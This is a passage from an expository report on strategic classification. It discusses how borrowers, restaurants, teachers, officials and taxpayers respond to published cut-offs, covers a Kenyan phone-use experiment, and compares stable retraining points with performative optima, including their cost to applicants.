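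This makes a large and precise response to 620 very unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed. Suppose scores are spread evenly over the 550 points, and 1% of borrowers respond perfectly and can raise their scores by up to 50 points. The borrowers who move up to 620 are then 0.09% of all borrowers. On a chart that groups scores in tens, they make the bar starting at 620 about 5% taller and the bars just below it 1% shorter.

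A smooth curve also has several possible explanations. Borrowers may never have tried to reach 620, for instance because they weren't about to apply for a loan, or they may have tried and missed because they couldn't control their scores precisely. A borrower who paid to join a stranger's old account could expect a higher score but presumably couldn't choose how many points to gain. Jagadeesan and colleagues also acknowledge that lenders may use different cut-offs and consider more than the score, which would blur any spike.

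Jagadeesan and colleagues' next example is Yelp, which rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. Restaurants could gain customers by posting fake reviews until their average just passes a rounding threshold. The paper cites Anderson and Magruder (2012), who found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at these thresholds.

A restaurant can pass a threshold with only a few fake reviews. One with 100 reviews averaging 3.7 needs four fake five-star reviews to reach 3.75, which rounds to four stars. But a single genuine one-star review would take it back below the threshold. Even if many restaurants aimed for exactly 3.75, later reviews would soon scatter their averages. The smooth distribution could therefore mean that few restaurants cheat, or that later reviews move their ratings away from the threshold. In the second case, the distribution would be smooth even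 if restaurants knew the rule perfectly.

### Cases of exact bunching

Sharp bunching does occur when someone knows the rule and controls the number. New York's Regents exams are high school exit exams with fixed passing scores. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite Dee and colleagues (2019), who found jumps in the distribution of scores at these cut-offs. Teachers caused the jumps by raising some students' scores to just above the cut-off while grading. Around 2012, reforms largely ended teachers' opportunity to do this, and the jumps disappeared.

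Students still had a strong incentive to pass after the reforms. But studying harder only raises a student's expected score, whereas a teacher grading the exam could add exactly the points the student needed. How precisely people respond to a cut-off therefore depends on the feature as well as on what they know. The exam scores used to train a model might spike near the cut-off under one grading procedure and be smoothly distributed under another.

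Officials also played a part in Colombia, where a poverty score decides who qualifies for social programs. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility cut-off around the time local officials learned the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put this manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families hiding their possessions and borrowing children.

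Tax cut-offs can be used to measure how many people don't respond. Suppose a country taxes all of a person's income at 5% if it is at most 100,000, and all of it at 7% if it is higher. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 93,930. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 102,150 would keep more by earning less. Economists call such a range dominated, because nobody who understood the rule and could adjust their income would choose to be in it. If a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the income distribution predicts 1,000 people in the range and 600 are there, about 60% have not responded.

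Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied Pakistani tax records in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*. They found large, sharp bunching on the low-tax side of the cut-offs, but most taxpayers in the dominated ranges, where reporting a lower income would have left them with more money after tax, had not responded. A population can therefore contain many people who respond precisely and many who don't respond at all, and such a mixture can leave a lender without a stable cut-off.

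The parallel has limits. Some of the taxpayers who stayed in the dominated range may have been slow to react, and delay affects retraining differently from permanent inaction. Others may have tried to leave the range and failed. Employees with fixed salaries presumably find it harder to adjust their income than the self-employed, so the people who don't respond are unlikely to be a random sample. Tax brackets also differ from a retrained model because a legislature sets them and nobody refits them to the latest data.

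### The experiment in Kenya

The most direct evidence on responses to a published formula comes from an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as digital lenders' apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people instead.

Each week, the app assigned every participant a rule at random. In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on behavior. Simple rules rewarded a single behavior, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high-income earners. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to find out how much they would earn by behaving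 differently.

People did respond to the payments. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the paper's later version, estimates that each extra cent per text raised the number of texts people sent by about 24.5 a week. Each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts has a standard error of 16 and is not statistically significant by itself, but a joint test of all the rewarded behaviors firmly rejects the hypothesis that none of them changed.

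Publishing the formula also affected how participants responded. Across all the complex rules, 75.4% of the estimated effects on behavior were in the rewarded direction when participants saw the formula, compared with 38.5% when they didn't. For high-income earners, the formula paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Participants who saw it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts than in control weeks. The standard errors were 12.9 and 11.0, so either change could be due to chance.

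According to an online appendix from August 2026, the experiment paid participants a linear function of their behavior, with a minimum of 50 shillings and a maximum of 1,000. Participants didn't have to reach any particular number of calls, so there was no decision boundary. The experiment therefore can't show that people both overshoot and undershoot a boundary even when they know the rule, although Jagadeesan and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

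The large standard errors don't measure how badly individuals aimed, because they also reflect small samples and ordinary week-to-week changes in phone use. The 2020 version lists only 91 person-weeks of data under the published standard formula for income. The experiment suggests that people respond imperfectly to a formula they can see, but it gives no value for σ, the typical error in the noisy-response model.

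The Kenya study is better evidence for the proportional responses assumed in the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. People changed their behavior roughly in proportion to the payment, although they reacted less to deductions than to rewards. This supports a finite sensitivity, at least when a lender adjusts loan sizes or interest rates on a sliding scale, but it isn't evidence of how people respond when the lender only accepts or rejects.

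The experiment also provides no estimate of p, the non-strategic share. The analysis includes only weeks in which a participant had accepted the offer and uploaded data on time, so it leaves out people who ignored the offers, who are probably the least strategic. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability find it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. But they shrank the differences between individuals and adjusted the most extreme values before calculating this spread, so the spread can't show how many people never respond.

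The researchers also preferred rules that they expected manipulation to affect strongly. Publishing a standard formula increased its prediction error by 23% on average, but the increase might be smaller for more typical rules.

### Errors that people share

In the noisy-response model, people's errors average out to zero. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who systematically misjudge a classifier's weights, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies support the idea that people have these biases. It also shows theoretically that a firm can be better or worse off with biased people than with fully rational ones.

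Shared errors also affect stability differently from random ones. Suppose that in the earlier uniform example, with a reach of 0.3, all strategic agents make the same mistake of 0.03 about the cut-off. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

If all applicants think the cut-off is 0.03 lower than it is, those who move stop just short of the real cut-off and the lender rejects them. The cut-off of 0.5 is then stable against changes of any size, for every p. The people gathered at 0.47 would mostly default, so the lender has no reason to accept them, and near 0.5 itself the data are the same as if nobody had reacted. However, applicants who keep making changes that gain them nothing would probably notice their mistake.

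If strategic people all think the cut-off is 0.03 higher than it is, they gather at 0.53 when the true cut-off is 0.5. For any p above 0, the 0.5 cut-off is stable against small changes, because only non-strategic people are left close to it. But a lender who refits fully would raise the cut-off to just above 0.53 to exclude the cluster. With p = 0.5, the cut-off goes from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, and then back to 0.50. Perfect responses produced the same kind of cycle, but the cut-off climbed more slowly. The average size of people's errors alone would therefore not be enough to predict whether retraining settles.

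### A jump caused by the institution

Gaps and spikes arise when people change their features. In Wisconsin's public schools, the outcome itself may jump at a cut-off because schools act on the prediction. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk.

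*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021 to estimate whether the high-risk label improved on-time graduation. Students just on either side of the cut-off have almost the same predicted risk, so a difference in their graduation rates would be due to the label. The estimated effect is a 5% increase in the chance of on-time graduation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%.

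The interval in this study includes zero, so the data are compatible with either a discontinuous jump or no jump, though Farina and Perdomo cite the study as having shown a jump. A small effect would not be surprising, because the state recommended but didn't require that schools start with high-risk students, and about two thirds of districts used the system regularly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

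But suppose the jump is real, and schools help every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%, which raises the student's actual chance by 5 percentage points. A student with a 70% chance without help gets a stable prediction of 75%. There is no stable prediction for a student with a 78% chance without help, because a prediction of 78% brings help, which raises the chance to 83%. A model retrained on such students then predicts 83%, so the help stops and the chance falls back to 78%. The same happens to everyone whose chance without help is between 75% and 80%, while predictions for all other students can settle.

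Schools that ignore the system correspond to non-strategic people. If a third of schools ignore it, and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, the average jump falls to 3.3 points and the unstable range shrinks to between 76.7% and 80%. The range disappears only if no school acts on the predictions.

Any such cycle would be very slow. Even for the oldest students, who were starting eighth grade, the state had to wait almost five years to learn whether they graduated on time. The system's 11 years were enough for only about two rounds of predictions and outcomes.

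### Inferring responses from data

A lender that can't run an experiment may try to infer how people respond from data it already has. *Microfoundation inference for strategic prediction*, presented at the machine learning conference AISTATS in 2025, compares the distribution of features before and after people encounter a model. It assumes that people weigh the benefit of a better prediction against the cost of changing, and estimates this cost with optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earth mover's distance. The paper tests the method on a credit-scoring data set.

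Such a method can estimate how hard it is for people to move if they respond optimally. But it assumes that they do, so it can't test whether they respond precisely. It can't distinguish someone who has never heard of the model from someone who finds it too hard to change.

The share of people left in the gap can be misleading for a similar reason. In the uniform example with a cut-off of 0.65, if 52% of people are non-strategic and the rest respond perfectly, the density at 0.5, halfway down the gap, falls to 52% of its original value. It falls by the same amount if everybody is strategic but misjudges the cut-off with a typical error of σ = 0.1. In the second case, a lender who assumed perfect responses and looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that about half the population was non-strategic.

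The two populations differ in other ways. In the first, 14% of all people are at exactly 0.65, while the second has a broad hump of scores around the cut-off. A lender that can follow individuals will also find that everyone at 0.5 in the first population started there, whereas about three quarters of those at 0.5 in the second moved up from lower scores.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest surveying people about how they perceive the classifier and using the answers to estimate σ. The Kenyan researchers' experience suggests caution. They asked experts and online workers how people would change their phone use for money, and their appendix compares the costs implied by the answers with those measured in the experiment. For sending texts, the cost implied by the survey was about 100 times too high.

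The survey was still useful for designing a payment formula. For income, a formula based on the survey's cost estimates achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement from using the experiment's estimates. But a lender who wants to know whether retraining will settle needs the size of the response, and the survey's estimate of that was far off. The participants didn't take the survey, and people may judge their own behavior better than outsiders do.

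### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows a deployed classifier through several rounds of retraining with a known share of non-strategic people. Björkegren and colleagues measured responses in the field but only simulated retraining. In their 2020 simulation, one of three behaviors predicts the right payment well but is easy to change. A rule that relies on it has a squared error of 0.27 if nobody reacts and 3,961 once people do. Retraining on only the latest data makes the weight on that behavior alternate between high and low. Retraining on all past data reduces the error to 8.4 after two refits and to 2.1 after 100. Everyone in the simulation responds optimally, so it does not test a mix of strategic and non-strategic people.

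A lender could settle much of the dispute with an experiment. It would randomly assign applicants to groups with different published cut-offs and record each person's features before and after the announcement. A control group, for whom the score had no consequences, would show how much features change anyway. Each person would need to face several cut-offs over time. Someone whose features never change more than the control group's at any cut-off is probably non-strategic. People who aim badly would respond to at least some of the cut-offs, and the lender could estimate σ from how far they miss.

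In the uniform example with p = 0.5, the locally stable cut-off survived full retraining if the typical error was more than about 8% of the reach, or about 4 points if borrowers can raise their credit scores by up to 50. Checking whether errors are that large would require quite precise measurement, and larger month-to-month fluctuations in scores could make it hard to tell. But such fluctuations would themselves fill the gap and flatten the spike.

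The lender would also have to approve some randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off. So far we have assumed that it learns everybody's outcome, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Without that information, it can't tell whether the non-strategic people just below the cut-off are good risks, and so whether it would gain by approving them.

Finally, at least one group's cut-off would have to follow the retrained model for longer than a full cycle. The cycle in the uniform example at p = 0.5 lasts 13 rounds, so a bank that retrains monthly would have to run the experiment for more than a year.

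## Whether a stable point is worth reaching

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but the performative optimum may have a lower loss once it is deployed. In favor of stability, Perdomo and colleagues point out that a lender can reach a stable point without knowing how people behave, and then has no reason to retrain. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a stable point is close to the optimum.

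### How far apart the two can be

Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex, the data are ε-sensitive, and the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the case z. Then every stable point θ_S and every optimum θ_O satisfy

|θ_O − θ_S| ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between them.

1. **Compare the models on the stable point's data.** θ_S is the best model there, so by strong convexity θ_O has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.
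2. **Switch to the optimum's data.** This moves the data by at most εd, so it lowers the loss of θ_O by at most L_zεd.
3. **Use the definition of the optimum.** On its own data, θ_O has a loss no higher than θ_S has on its own. The reduction in step 2 must therefore cover the disadvantage in step 1, so γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives the bound.

If the loss also changes by at most L_θ per unit of change in the model, the stable point's loss exceeds the optimum's by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ.

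A share p of non-strategic people multiplies ε by 1 − p, which tightens the bound, but the actual distance between the stable point and the optimum can still grow. In the account-use example with b = −1.5 and only strategic customers, the prediction 0.4 is both stable and optimal, because it equals their average use. If half the customers are non-strategic, the stable prediction is 0.571 but the optimum is 0.483. (This calculation and those below for the account-use and uniform examples are not from the papers.) Lowering the prediction by one unit increases the error for non-strategic customers by one unit, but reduces it for strategic customers by 2.5 units, because their use also rises by 1.5. Refitting does not account for that rise, so it settles above the optimum.

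The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the only stable point is the worst model available. The outcome is εθ, and the loss of model φ is −βφ times the outcome, plus (γ/2)φ². On its own data, model θ therefore has a loss of

(γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The stable point is 0. If ρ = εβ/γ is above 1/2, the expression in brackets is negative, and 0 has the highest loss of any allowed model. Yet retraining converges to 0 whenever ρ is below 1. For example, suppose β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8, and θ lies between −10 and 10. A lender who starts at the optimum, 10, retrains to 8, then 6.4, and so on toward 0, while its loss rises from −30 to −19.2, then −12.3, and approaches 0. The bound guarantees only that the optimum is within 16 of the stable point, but every allowed model is within 10 of it.

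In this case, having enough non-strategic people makes the stable point optimal. If a share p of people have an outcome of 0 whatever the lender deploys, this happens once (1 − p)ρ is below 1/2. At ρ = 0.8, p must be above 37.5%.

### What it takes to find the optimum

More generally, Miller and colleagues prove that a model's loss on the data it produces is a convex function of the model if ρ ≤ 1/2 and the data satisfy mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that any fixed model has no higher loss on the data produced by a weighted average of two models than on a mixture of the two models' data with the same weights. Adding non-strategic people preserves this condition and lowers ρ to (1 − p)ρ. For some simple responses, such as shifts proportional to θ, the loss can be convex however strong the feedback is.

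When the loss after people respond to the model is convex in the model's parameters, a lender can find the optimum by deploying slightly altered models and moving toward those with lower losses. This is slow, and some applicants face worse models along the way. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating how the data respond to the model and then calculating the optimum from that estimate. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a lender using a cut-off has to learn only about people close enough to cross it, if nobody goes to more trouble to cross it than acceptance is worth.

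Pursuing the optimum also raises an ethical objection. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning means predicting the current data better, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to predict. The optimal model in the coin example steers by exaggerating the difference between two groups of borrowers. A lender that retrains can also widen such a difference, but it doesn't choose its model for that purpose.

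### Moving at the same time and moving first

At a stable point, the model is the lender's best response to people's behavior. In strategic classification, people's behavior is also their best response to the model, so a stable point is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which both sides move simultaneously. The optimum is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the lender commits to a model first and anticipates how people will respond. Because the lender could always commit to the stable model, it does at least as well at the optimum as at a stable point.

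Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show what the lender gains by committing. A designer wants to know a person's natural value η on some measure, meaning the value it would have if nothing depended on it. The designer observes

x = η + mwg,

where w is the weight the designer's rule puts on x, g is the person's gaming ability, and m reflects how easy the measure is to manipulate. The rule's estimate of η is wx plus a constant.

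Suppose m = 1 and η and g are uncorrelated with variance 1. A designer who ignores manipulation sets w = 1. Each refit replaces w with 1/(1 + w²), so the next weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and retraining settles at 0.68. The best weight for a designer who can commit is 0.59. With the best constant, the mean squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴, which is 0.289 at the optimal weight, 0.318 at the stable weight and 1 at w = 1, the same as when x is ignored.

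The stable weight is already the best one for the current data, so reducing it slightly loses almost no accuracy on those data. But people then manipulate less, so x predicts η better. This gain in accuracy is proportional to the reduction, while the loss is proportional to its square, so some reduction always improves accuracy overall. The designer must not refit afterwards, because refitting to the data produced by the weight 0.59 would raise the weight to 0.74.

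All the error in this model comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone had the same ability, x would rise equally for all, and the designer could subtract the rise. Mixing strategic and non-strategic people creates such differences. If a share p of people has g = 0 and the rest have g = 2, the variance of g is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5, as in the example. At p = 0 or p = 1 the variance is zero, and a weight of 1 is both stable and optimal. In this model, as in the account-use example, a stable point and the optimum coincide until the two groups are mixed.

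Not every lender can commit to underusing credit data. Frankel and Kartik point out that doing so puts a bank with many competitors at a disadvantage. Competition leads such a bank to the stable rule, whether or not anyone prefers it. A dominant search engine or marketplace has more freedom to choose its rule.

### Letting the applicants lead

So far, this report has assumed that people respond to each model before the lender refits it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of the two sides decides who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt to it, and the filter's owner leads. But if the owner retrains every few hours and spammers revise their emails once a week, the filter changes many times between revisions. The spammers then lead, and they do best by choosing emails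 that provoke a mild reaction from the retrained filter. The paper cites ride-share drivers who logged off together so that the platform's algorithm would raise prices.

Both sides can be better off when the agents lead. In one of the paper's examples, a learner predicts an outcome by linear regression, and all agents shift their features by the same amount, up to a limit B, to raise their predictions. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and B = 2. If the learner leads, its loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.4, and the agents raise their average prediction by 0.4. If the agents lead, the learner's loss falls to 0.25 and the agents' gain rises to 0.5. Agents who lead shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner rely less on those features. When B is at most 1, it makes no difference who leads.

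This result requires the agents to act as a group. A single loan applicant has no influence on the next model and gains nothing by holding back. The regression also has no constant term, which the learner could use to subtract a shift common to everyone. The example is therefore weak evidence about lending, but it shows that a learner that retrains quickly can end up at the point that is best for the people it is trying to predict.

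### The optimal cut-off in a mixed population

Under perfect best response, the mixed population in the uniform example has no stable cut-off, but it does have an optimal one. A cut-off of θ accepts non-strategic people with features of at least θ, and strategic people whose original features were at least θ − Δ. For cut-offs between Δ and 1, the error rate is therefore

1/4 + p(θ − 1/2)² + (1 − p)(θ − 1/2 − Δ)².

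The lowest point of this curve is at

θ_O = 1/2 + (1 − p)Δ.

The optimum exists for every p and moves smoothly from 1/2 + Δ when everyone is strategic to 1/2 when nobody is. The error rate can also be written as

1/4 + p(1 − p)Δ² + (θ − θ_O)².

No rule can avoid the first term, because people's outcomes are uncertain. The second is the loss from using one cut-off for two groups that need different ones. It is largest at p = 0.5, like the variance in Frankel and Kartik's model. The third is the loss from missing the optimum.

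The table compares the optimum with endless retraining for Δ = 0.3. It also includes a lender who raises the cut-off to the turning point τ(p), where retraining would drop it back to 0.5, and keeps it there. The last three columns give the error rate in percentage points above 25%. The figures for the retraining cycle assume a very fine grid of cut-offs.

| Non-strategic share p | Optimal cut-off | At the optimum | Staying at τ(p) | Average over the cycle |
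|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.797 | 0.09 | 2.26 | 5.21 |
| 0.19 | 0.743 | 1.39 | 2.40 | 4.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 2.25 | 2.32 | 3.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.575 | 1.69 | 1.75 | 1.83 |

Cycling causes many more errors than the optimal cut-off when nearly everyone is strategic. The optimal cut-off is then close to 0.8, while the cycling cut-off never rises above 0.65 and keeps returning to 0.5. At p = 0.19, cycling adds 4.5 points to the error rate, and the optimal cut-off adds 1.4. At p = 0.75, the optimal cut-off lies within the range of the cycle, and the two error rates differ by less than 0.2 points. A lender with mostly non-strategic applicants would gain little accuracy by ending the cycle.

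Stability makes little difference to these results. The turning point isn't stable, but at p = 0.5 staying there is almost as good as the optimum. The stable cut-off from the least-squares example did worse than the cycle. Even when everyone is strategic, retraining from 0.5 stops at 0.65, the least accurate of the stable cut-offs. The error rate there is 27.25%, compared with 25% at the optimum of 0.8.

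A lender that refitted at the optimal cut-off would move away from it, just as retraining moved the cut-off away from 0.65 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.5, where 0.65 is the optimum, the lender would expect lowering the cut-off to 0.5 to give an error rate of 26.1%, but the actual rate would be 29.5%. To avoid this, the lender has to compare cut-offs by the error rates it measures after deploying them. Because the error curve here is a parabola, three deployments would be enough to locate its lowest point, provided the lender also learns the outcomes of people it rejects.

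### Who pays for accuracy

A higher cut-off can benefit the lender but impose costs on applicants. Milli and colleagues measure these costs by the social burden, which is the average cost that people with a positive outcome (in lending, those who would repay) would have to bear to get a positive decision. The measure counts the full cost of reaching the cut-off, even for people who would choose not to bear it.

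For a fully strategic population, Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can improve on the accuracy of the non-strategic cut-off only by increasing the social burden. They regard this as a reason to prefer stable cut-offs, since the lower ones are easier on applicants than the optimum. In the uniform example, suppose the effort of moving a distance Δ exactly offsets the value of acceptance. The burden at cut-off θ is then θ³/(3Δ). With Δ = 0.3, the burden is 0.31 times the value of acceptance at the lowest stable cut-off (θ = 0.65) and 0.57 times that value at the optimum (θ = 0.8). Retraining reaches the lowest stable cut-off, which is the worst of the stable cut-offs for the lender and the best for applicants.

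Applicants may even fare better under the cycle. At p = 0.19, the average burden over a cycle is 0.21, compared with 0.46 at the optimum. However, this measure doesn't include the effort of keeping up with a cut-off that moves every month.

The burden also falls unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If a point is equally hard for everyone to gain, raising the cut-off widens the gap in burden between the two groups. Raising it also widens the gap when two groups have the same scores but one finds it harder to improve them. The researchers used real credit scores but assumed how hard they are to change.

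The conflict between accuracy and burden is less clear when people's efforts change their outcomes. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies workers who decide whether to acquire a skill that employers can measure only imperfectly. If hiring an unskilled worker costs the employer nothing, an employer who only reacts to the current workforce hires everyone. Nobody then has a reason to train, so the stable outcome is a workforce without skills. An employer who anticipates how workers will respond sets a standard that makes training worthwhile. The paper proves that, under certain market conditions, optimal policies lead more workers to acquire skills than stable policies do, and are at least as good for the employer. But in its simulations of a more complex labor market, workers' total welfare, after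 accounting for the cost of acquiring skills, was generally lower under optimal policies.

### The cost of assuming that everyone is strategic

A lender may set its cut-off too high if it calculates the optimum by assuming that everyone best responds perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all populations in which nobody spends more on moving than acceptance is worth and nobody gets a worse decision because the cut-off falls. Under mild further assumptions, they prove that among these populations the optimal cut-off, and therefore the social burden, is highest when everyone best responds perfectly. In their simulation of 100,000 people, both fall as the non-strategic share rises. When everyone is strategic, both also fall as responses become noisier.

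They conclude that a decision-maker shouldn't choose the most harmful of several plausible models of applicants' behavior. This is an odd way to choose between factual assumptions, since a harsh assumption could still be correct. The uniform example suggests a reason that doesn't depend on concern for applicants. If half the population is non-strategic, a lender who assumes that everyone is strategic sets the cut-off at 0.8, and one who assumes that nobody is sets it at 0.5. Both cut-offs are 0.15 away from the optimum and have an error rate of 29.5%, so the higher one is no more accurate, but its social burden is about four times as high.

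Non-strategic people with good prospects lose most from a high cut-off. The optimal cut-off rejects all those with features between 0.5 and θ_O, although each is more likely to repay than to default. They are (1 − p)Δ of the non-strategic group, or 15% at p = 0.5 and 24% at p = 0.19. The smaller the group, the larger the share the lender rejects, because errors on that group count for less in the total. At p = 0.19, the lender rejects a non-strategic applicant with a 74% chance of repaying and accepts a strategic one with a 45% chance. The social burden doesn't fully reflect this unfairness, because it counts what the rejected applicant would have had to spend to reach the cut-off but not the loan they fail to get.
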